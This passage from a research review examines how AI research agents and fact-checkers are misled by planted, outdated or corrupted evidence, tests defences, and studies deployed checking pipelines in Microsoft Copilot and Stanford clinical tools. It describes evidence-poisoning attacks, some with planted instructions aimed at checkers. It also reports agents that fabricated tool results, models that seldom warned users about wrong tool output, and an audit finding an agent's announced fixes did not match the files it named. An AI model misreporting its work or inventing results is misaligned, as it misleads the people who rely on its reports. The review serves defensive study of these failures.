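*DRNoise* leaves open whether a separate checker would have caught the errors. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, using agents that run many searches and write a long report. They planted documents supporting a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks. No report adopted the false conclusion without these documents, but when one was present, an average of 54.7% did across two agent designs and three models.

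The checker was a second agent based on the same model. It went through the finished report claim by claim, searched for evidence in the same contaminated collection as the first agent, and corrected the text. Zhu and colleagues also tried an instruction to treat retrieved information as unverified until other evidence confirmed it. The ranges cover three models in one agent design, with three planted documents per task.

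| Defence | Reports that adopted the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| None | 60% to 76% |
| Instruction to verify | 37% to 57% |
| Checking agent | 20% to 58% |
| Both | 15% to 62% |

The checking agent helped every model, even though it had no source of its own. The collection still contained true evidence, and a search about one claim may find documents that a broad search missed. With Intern-S1-Pro, the weakest of the three models, 58% of reports still adopted the false conclusion after the check. Adding the instruction raised this to 62%. The checking agent may have found the planted documents again and accepted them, which is the kind of failure that the theory of shared sources predicts.

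When the false documents arrived before the research began, 40.5% of reports adopted their conclusion, compared with 85.5% when they arrived just before the agent wrote its report. A check that runs before the last document arrives would therefore miss the documents most likely to mislead the agent.

### Replacing the evidence one document at a time

The true evidence stayed available in these experiments, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced it in *GPE*. Their checkers received a claim and three documents and chose one of six labels, which ranged from "true" to "false" and included "uncertain". For each of 638 claims on subjects such as politics, medicine and history, the researchers swapped none, one, two or all three documents for misleading ones, while the claim and its correct label stayed the same.

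The experiment tested four checking methods. One prompts a model for a single judgement, and RAFTS builds arguments for and against the claim. SAFE, Google DeepMind's evaluator, checks one fact at a time, and STEEL assesses the evidence in several stages. The table gives accuracy under the most damaging of four kinds of contamination, in which documents look genuine but misstate key facts.

| Model and method | No false documents | One | Two | Three |
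|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, single judgement | 52.7% | 39.2% | 30.4% | 8.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, RAFTS | 49.8% | 31.5% | 26.5% | 12.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, SAFE | 46.2% | 27.1% | 16.6% | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, STEEL | 52.5% | 30.6% | 22.7% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5.4, single judgement | 50.2% | 38.7% | 33.2% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.4, RAFTS | 51.7% | 9.2% | 7.1% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.4, SAFE | 49.2% | 16.8% | 11.0% | 4.4% |
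| GPT-5.4, STEEL | 53.9% | 32.9% | 17.1% | 6.3% |

The scores with clean evidence are low partly because the checker must choose the exact label. On a measure that gives partial credit for near misses, the single judgement by DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 84.4% with clean evidence and 27.0% with three false documents.

Random guessing among six labels would be right 17% of the time. With three false documents, seven of the eight combinations did worse than that, so the checkers were mostly reaching wrong verdicts because they followed the false evidence.

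More elaborate checking gave no general protection. With one or two false documents of this kind, the single judgement was the most accurate method for both models. SAFE's results suggest that splitting a claim into facts helps little if the checker then compares each fact with bad evidence. STEEL did much better when the planted text contained instructions for the checker. With GPT-5.4 and all three documents replaced, its accuracy fell only to 42.8%, but it was not similarly resistant to ordinary-looking falsehoods.

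Each combination ran only once, so small differences may be due to chance. The scoring also counts a checker as wrong if it answers "uncertain" because its documents conflict, unless "uncertain" was already the correct label. The accuracy figures therefore exaggerate the harm for a pipeline whose gate holds such cases for a person to review.

Zhu and colleagues found a different pattern when they added documents without removing any. The rate of false conclusions rose from 54.7% with one document to 61.0% with three, then fell to 58.3% with five. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), models accepted a fabricated claim 88.1% of the time when one of ten search results supported it, and at least 98.0% of the time when five or more did. One false document can therefore cause most of the errors that several would, if nothing else in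 the search results plainly contradicts it.

### Outdated guidelines and faulty tools

A reference can mislead without anyone tampering with it. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which official guidance or rules had changed, in medicine, law, software and online platform policies. One is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule *Chevron*, a long-standing precedent on how far courts should defer to federal agencies. The researchers gave models a document based on the old guidance and counted only questions each model had answered correctly without it.

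When given the outdated document, a Llama model abandoned 30% of its correct answers and a Qwen model abandoned 37%. When the prompt instructed the models to follow the document, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. In a separate test, GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers. A checker would make the equivalent mistake if an old reference caused it to raise a false alarm.

Ahmed and colleagues also tested what information a model needs to avoid this. They kept the old document and changed only the date on which the model had to answer, so that the guidance was still valid on one date and obsolete on the other. Dates alone made little difference. When the prompt stated when the guidance stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B gave the appropriate answer on both dates in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B did so in 47 cases when the prompt stated this in a sentence and in all 50 when it used a small table.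 Smaller models improved less.

A firm that records when each contract ends could therefore show that date to the checker, which seems more promising than ranking new documents higher. Ahmed and colleagues found that ranking partly by recency lowered the rate of overturned answers by only 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, and only when the dates were accurate. Tracking versions may work better than recency alone. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) cites 90% accuracy on questions about document versions for VersionRAG, a search system that records how documents replace one another, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval.

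Tools can also return plausible but wrong results. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested 14 models with corrupted output from web search, a code runner and a second language-model agent. On average, the models adopted more than a third of the wrong results from each tool, and 68.0% of those from web search. In their reasoning, the models sometimes questioned a result or even included the right answer, but they rarely warned the user.

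A bad reference can be worse than none. In *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026), agents that benefited from accurate tool feedback did worse with persistently misleading feedback than with no feedback.

### Controlling who can write to a source and how much it counts

The most direct defence against planting is to limit who can add or change documents. Agentic fact-checkers need some protection of this kind, because *Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) showed that an adversary can mislead them through their evidence and that the existing defences tested were ineffective. A payments ledger that accepts entries only from the bank's system is much harder to contaminate than a collection gathered from the open web. Even a small amount of planted text can have a large effect. In *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (Qazi, McCrae and Nasir, 2026), planted sentences made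 up at most 7.4% of a collection but as much as 35.2% of the search results.

Write restrictions do not protect against a clause that was correct when an authorised person filed it but has since lapsed, or against honest mistakes by people who have permission to write.

A second defence is to give some sources more weight than others. Agents already do this to some extent, but they seem to judge sources largely by appearance. In *DRNoise*, GPT-5.4's conditional deference was 84.0% when the false claim came from a trade review, 82.7% when it was presented as an official audit report, and 54.3% when it came from an anonymous forum post. Zhu and colleagues found that 61.0% of reports adopted a false conclusion from documents styled as research papers, compared with 37.5% for social-media posts.

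An official look is easy to imitate, so giving more weight to references that look official also gives convincing forgeries more influence. The weight should depend on something the checker can verify, such as a signature that identifies the issuer, or on a rule the firm sets in advance.

### Adding a second source

An independent source can expose an error in the first source. In a partial test of this in *DRNoise*, the researchers replaced one chain of records with a report that stated the correct answer directly, giving the agent a plain true statement to set against the plain false one. GPT-5.4's correct answers rose from 12 to 63 out of 100. It still gave the planted answer on 29 of the 81 tasks it had solved with the clean collection, so having a second source didn't ensure that the agent used it well. The second source also needs a separate origin, as a bank statement does.

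The way Zhu and colleagues built their test documents hints at what a checker with cleaner sources could do. Five models with web search examined each document on its own, and the researchers kept only documents that all five classified as misleading. The three models that powered the research agents were among the five. As checkers with a narrow question and a search outside the contaminated collection, they had rejected material that the agents later accepted. This doesn't show how often checkers detect misleading documents, because the researchers discarded or rewrote every document that fooled a checker.

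### Detecting contaminated evidence

Qazi and colleagues tried to filter out planted sentences before the checker reads them. Their filter, GLAD, takes the 20 sentences that a search returns for a claim and scores each one on how much its meaning differs from that of the other 19 and how far its vocabulary is from that of the largest group. It then discards the ten sentences with the highest combined scores.

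GLAD removed 70% to 86% of the planted sentences, depending on the dataset and embedding model. It always discards half of what it receives, so discarding sentences at random would remove about 50% of the planted ones. The vocabulary score alone removed only 17% to 27%, but it improved the results when combined with the other score.

The checker in this experiment was DeBERTa, a small text classifier that the researchers trained for the task. On LIAR-RAW, a set of political claims with six labels, contamination lowered its F1 from 0.27 to 0.14 or 0.13. GLAD restored F1 to about 0.24, recovering 73% to 80% of the loss. On RAWFC, a dataset with three labels, contamination caused a much smaller loss.

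On clean collections, GLAD changed F1 by at most 0.012, which is less than the variation between repeated runs. It makes no additional calls to a language model, but the search must return twice as many sentences as the checker will use.

These figures may not hold in a working pipeline. Qazi and colleagues contaminated the checker's training evidence but not its test evidence, so the experiment measures the harm from training on bad evidence, not from looking it up later. A single model also generated all the planted sentences, without tailoring them to the filter.

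A filter that removes outliers also depends on most of the retrieved evidence being sound. If a search returns nine copies of last year's contract and one of the current contract, GLAD might discard the current one as an outlier. The small loss in performance on clean collections doesn't rule this out, because an average over many claims can hide such cases.

### Returning "unresolved"

The checker can return "unresolved" when the evidence conflicts or runs out. In one *DRNoise* task about a code name, the agent searched twice and found the false document along with four true records. The true records were compatible with both the planted answer and the correct one. The agent gave the planted answer, although "unresolved" would have fitted the evidence and prompted another search. "Unresolved" is preferable in practice because, as *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) explains, later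 steps can recover from a plain report that data are unavailable but not from an invented result that nobody notices.

Models differ in how readily they do this. In one task from *AgentAbstain* (2026), the instructions required a verification tool that didn't exist. One model made up the result without calling any tool, while GPT-5.5 reported that the tool was unavailable and Claude Opus 4.7 offered the user three ways to proceed. In another task, Gemini 3 Flash called a tool that could not test whether a set of events was physically plausible, and treated its output as proof that the timestamps were in order. A gate could prevent this by accepting a tool's verdict only on the kinds of claim the tool can check.

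This defence depends on a visible gap or conflict. A checker whose only record is wrong has no reason to return "unresolved".

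## Observations of pipelines in use

Unlike experimenters, companies and hospitals that run checking pipelines rarely remove or corrupt one part at a time. Their reports are good evidence of errors, delays and upkeep in real work, but weaker evidence of which part produced a result.

### A second model that rewrites the draft

In March 2026 Microsoft added a feature called Critique to Researcher, the agent in its Copilot office software that searches the web and a firm's own files and writes long reports. In *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, a Microsoft employee posting as gauravanand (2026) says that one model plans the work, searches and writes a draft, and a second model reviews the draft and produces an improved report. According to Microsoft's support page, GPT writes the draft and Claude reviews it.

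The reviewer considers whether the sources are reputable, whether the report covers the whole request, and whether every key claim has a precise citation. The user then receives the reviewer's version. Because the reviewer doesn't accept or reject the draft, the test gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate.

Microsoft tested Critique on DRACO, a benchmark of 100 research tasks in ten domains. Researchers at Perplexity and several universities based the tasks on real requests. GPT-5.2 graded each report against criteria written for that task, and Microsoft averaged five runs per task. Critique scored higher than the single-model version of Researcher by 3.33 points in breadth and depth, 3.04 in presentation and 2.58 in factual accuracy. The gains were statistically significant in every domain except academic questions and "needle in a haystack" tasks, where the scores varied widely.

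The two versions of Researcher differ in at least four ways, and each would need its own comparison.

| Possible cause of the gain | A comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| A model from another developer | Have GPT review its own draft under the same instructions |
| More computation | Give the single model the same total budget |
| Rewriting | Have Claude rewrite the draft without checking its sources |
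| Stricter rules about sources | Put the same rules in the single model's instructions |

Breadth and presentation improved more than accuracy, which suggests that much of the gain came from rewriting. New evidence probably contributed little, since gauravanand attributes the better citations mainly to better use of sources the system already had. The reviewer, a different model, may also have caught errors that GPT would have missed, because models from different developers share only some of their mistakes. One weakness is that the reviewer writes last, so no other model checks the sentences it adds.

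These are Microsoft's own figures, and the grader came from the same developer as the drafting model. A generally lenient grader would raise both scores equally, but one biased toward fuller, better organised reports would score the version with a reviewer higher even when the facts are the same.

Critique is still a preview. Users must belong to Microsoft's early-access programme, and their administrator must allow Anthropic's models. At launch, gauravanand wrote that Critique would run by default under the "Auto" setting, but Microsoft (2026) later revised its notice to administrators to say that it runs when the user selects "Critique". In April, the company's roadmap scheduled general release for July 2026. The August update of the same entry, Microsoft's *RM558538* (2026), moved the release to December and still listed the feature as in development.

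### Changing the checker in Nomad

In *Nomad*, a document-exploring system, the isolated checker has the same data and tools as the executor. Jia and colleagues came closer to a controlled test by keeping OpenAI's o3 as the executor while trying three different models as the checker.

Each finished report received a factuality score from 0 to 100. A model extracts the claims from the report, and a judge compares each claim with its cited sources. A supported claim scores 100, a partly supported claim 50, and an unsupported claim 0. A claim without a citation scores 30, so a report with no citations would also score 30.

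| Task | Llama-3.3-70B | o4-mini | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and development, with a document collection | 50.9 | 54.1 | 48.5 |
| Research on AI agents, with a document collection | 45.5 | 46.7 | 40.0 |
| Health and development, web only | 59.5 | 67.8 | 39.7 |
| Research on AI agents, web only | 68.2 | 56.2 | 48.1 |

The choice of checker changed factuality by 6 to 7 points when the pipeline had a document collection, and by 20 to 28 points when it had only the web. This may be because somebody had already chosen the documents in the collections, while on the web the checker had to recognise bad sources itself. No model was the best checker on every task. Llama beat o4-mini by 12 points on one web task but lost to it by 8 on the other.

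Changing the executor produced the opposite pattern. Replacing o3 with GPT-5 raised factuality by 14.7 and 8.2 points with the collections, but by only 1.2 and 2.4 points with the web alone. Each score comes from at most 35 reports, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

The scores also cover a lot of text that the checker never saw. The checker checks a short statement of the finding, and another component then writes the full report from the executor's trace. A later step repairs the citations, but if it can't find a source for a claim, it leaves the claim in without a citation.

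One of the paper's examples shows how a doubtful claim can get through. The executor's finding was that hiring more health and care workers would create jobs, help women and young people, and protect workers' share of national income from automation. The checker confirmed several supporting facts, such as a projected shortage of 11 million health workers by 2030, but labeled the effect on workers' share of income as only an inference. The finding still scored 8 out of 10 and passed, though it would have failed if every claim had been required to pass. The plan for the report then included a projected figure for that effect.

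Jia and colleagues never ran *Nomad* without a checker, and they list measuring the checker's contribution as future work. *Nomad* scored higher on factuality in all four settings than GPT Researcher, an open-source system that also used o3, but the two systems differ in much more than the checker, including how they store citations. OpenAI's o3-deep-research, a commercial research system, scored 11 to 37 points higher than *Nomad*, so adding a separate checker was not enough to produce the most factual reports. Jia and colleagues also used *Nomad* on confidential company documents, but they describe only their impressions of that work.

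### Ten fixes that an agent had announced

In *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, Lei and Lei (2026) compared an agent's reports of its own work with the files it said it had changed. The agent coordinates AITRAP, a live platform where 19 agents build a shared collection of solved problems. When it fixes a fault in the platform's code, it announces the fix to all the other agents. From 179 announcements between 31 August and 12 October 2026, Lei and Lei extracted all ten claims that a named file now contained a particular safeguard.

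They then used fixed rules, with no language model, to search each named file for the safeguard. Six claims passed and four failed, which gives the paper's headline failure rate of 40%. The four failures had different causes.

| Failures | What Lei and Lei found |
|---|---|
| 2 | The safeguard was in a different file from the one announced |
| 1 | The safeguard was in a file with the right name, in a folder outside the search |
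| 1 | The safeguard was present after all, and they could not reproduce their own verdict |

The safeguard existed somewhere in all four cases, so the 40% isn't the share of fixes that nobody made. Two of the failures look like false alarms by the audit. In the other two, the agent may have edited the wrong file, or edited the right one and reported the wrong name. Lei and Lei point out that only the edit history or observation of the running system could show which happened.

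Another of their tests seems to be backwards. It requires the file to have been last modified at or after the time of the announcement, and three claims failed it. But if an agent makes a fix and then announces it, the file will normally have been last modified before the announcement, so an honest report could fail the test.

Ten cases are also too few for a precise estimate. The 95% interval for the failure rate is 12% to 74% if all four failures count, and 3% to 56% if only the two clear discrepancies do. Lei and Lei checked every such claim on the platform, so they couldn't have narrowed the interval by collecting more. One of them also operates the announcing agent, but the paper describes only their two other agents as based on language models. The announcements may therefore not come from a language model, so the result is a poor guide to how often such models misreport their actions.

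The audit shows that an announcement is weak evidence of a fix, and that a simple search can find some wrong entries. These errors can spread, because another agent that treats a safeguard as active may skip its own precautions. However, the search only confirms that the code contains a safeguard and doesn't run it, so a safeguard with a bug would pass.

### Clinical summaries checked against patient records

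In hospitals, the patient's record can serve as a reference for much of what a summary might say. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, a Stanford Medicine system that lets clinicians question a language model that has been given a patient's record. After a pilot, Stanford opened the system to its physicians and advanced practice providers in September 2025. Over the next three months, 1,075 trained users held about 23,000 sessions.

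Summaries were the most common request. To monitor them, the team adapted a method from *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), which checks the statements in a clinical text against the patient's record. They counted two kinds of unsupported claim. Hallucinations have no basis in the record (for example, a procedure that nobody documented), while inaccuracies contradict it (for example, a laboratory value of 5.0 when the record has 3.5).

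| | Pilot, July 2025 | Routine use, September to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | 447 | 719 |
| Hallucinations per summary | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Inaccuracies per summary | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| Summaries with at most one unsupported claim | 44% | 50% |

The figures for routine use come from a 10% sample of conversations. Many of these errors came from misreading the record rather than from missing evidence, because the executor had the record when it made them. Human reviewers of the pilot's errors mostly found events in the wrong order, confused numbers, actions credited to the wrong person, and wrong inferences about the plan of care.

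These checks happen after the clinician has read the summary, so they can't block an error. Stanford instead relies on clinicians to verify the output before they base a decision on it, and requires them to watch a training video with that instruction. Their feedback is a poor substitute for the automatic check. Only about 5% of users gave any, and 67% of their ratings of summaries were positive, although half the summaries in the sample had two or more unsupported claims.

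The count of unsupported claims depends on the checker's accuracy, which another clinical experiment suggests can be a serious problem. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), a checker compared medical answers with cardiology guidelines. Only 45% to 51% of the claims it marked as refuted were real hallucinations. The other flags could come from checker mistakes, answers that followed another source, or differences between guideline versions.

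If the ChatEHR checker were equally imprecise, the true figure would be 1.0 to 1.2 unsupported claims per summary instead of 2.33, before adding any it missed. The two checkers use different methods and references, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why a checker that is useful for monitoring might be unsuitable as a gate. At a gate, a false alarm removes a correct statement about a patient rather than distorting a monthly average.

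A smaller pilot at Stanford tested MedAgentBrief, a tool that checks its summaries before physicians receive them. It uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft a summary of a hospital stay, refine it and check it for hallucinations. According to the medical information service epocrates, it links each statement to the note it came from. For ten weeks, the tool emailed drafts overnight to the 11 attending physicians on one ward, who could use, edit or ignore them. Stanford University (2026) reports that the physicians adopted the tool more readily than the researchers had expected.

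Digital Watch's *Stanford Medicine pilot finds safe use of AI in clinical summaries* says that physicians reported omissions in 25% of 100 summaries, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. They rated most of the unedited summaries as harmless. One was initially rated likely to cause moderate harm, but independent reviewers later decided it posed no risk.

The 2% isn't comparable to ChatEHR's 0.73 hallucinations per summary, because the tasks differed and busy physicians reported the errors in one pilot, while software searched the record in the other. The reported results also include no version of MedAgentBrief without its check. The high share of omissions fits the design, since checking a draft's statements can't reveal what the draft leaves out.

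### Delay, cost and upkeep

These systems differ in when the check runs and in whether a bad verdict can stop anything.

| System | When the check runs | Result of a bad verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Critique | Before delivery | The reviewer rewrites the report |
| *Nomad* | Before the full report | Another attempt, and eventually no report |
| AITRAP audit | Up to six weeks after the announcement | No automatic effect |
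| ChatEHR | After use, on a sample | Information for the team that runs it |
| MedAgentBrief | Before the overnight email | The physician still decides what to use |

Only *Nomad* has a check that can hold back its output, a report that nobody is waiting for. MedAgentBrief runs overnight, so it doesn't delay its users either. In ChatEHR, where clinicians wait at the screen, most answers arrive in under 20 seconds. Answers from larger records can take up to 50 seconds, and about two thirds of that time is spent assembling the record. Checking summaries before delivery would add to the wait.

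A check that runs after an agent acts can also leave an error in place for a long time. In a stress test on AITRAP, an agent run by Lei and Lei withdrew 50 entries in under a second. Nobody noticed for at least six hours, and then another agent's public post, rather than the platform's monitoring, revealed the change.

ChatEHR's model calls cost about $0.16 per query, or $1,500 a month. Those figures cover answering questions but not the staff who maintain the system. Microsoft's launch post for Critique gives no figures for cost or delay, and a reader's question about its effect on token use had no answer in the published thread. Jia and colleagues leave the cost of each verified finding to future work.

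Pipelines also take up the reader's time. Shah and colleagues estimate that ChatEHR could save about $2.2 million of clinicians' time a year, but they assumed that each query saves ten minutes and did not measure it. In the MedAgentBrief pilot, physicians felt that they saved more than ten minutes per summary, but the record system's logs showed that five of seven physicians saved at most 2.9 minutes, a difference that was not statistically significant. Checking the output may take up some of the time saved on writing.

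The people who maintain the reference also vary. Critique and *Nomad* depend on web publishers and on the people who supply documents. In a hospital, clinicians update the patient record in their ordinary work, so the checker's developers don't have to. However, a mistake in a note can reach both the summary and the check. More than half of ChatEHR sessions also draw on records from other institutions. In one case, almost 70 laboratory stains had failed to identify a tumour, and ChatEHR found an earlier diagnosis from outside the hospital that helped specialists identify it.

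The software that retrieves the record also needs maintenance. For ChatEHR's seven fixed tasks, such as screening patients for transfer, the team keeps test sets with clinician-reviewed answers. It periodically re-extracts some of the same patients' data to detect failed retrievals or changes in how staff document care. It also repeats the tests whenever a supplier updates or withdraws a model.

User reports can't replace this work, because people tend to send fewer of them over time. Griot's *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records* describes another hospital assistant in routine use. Feedback fell after the pilot even though clinicians kept using the system, and Griot concludes that hospitals need automated monitoring as well.
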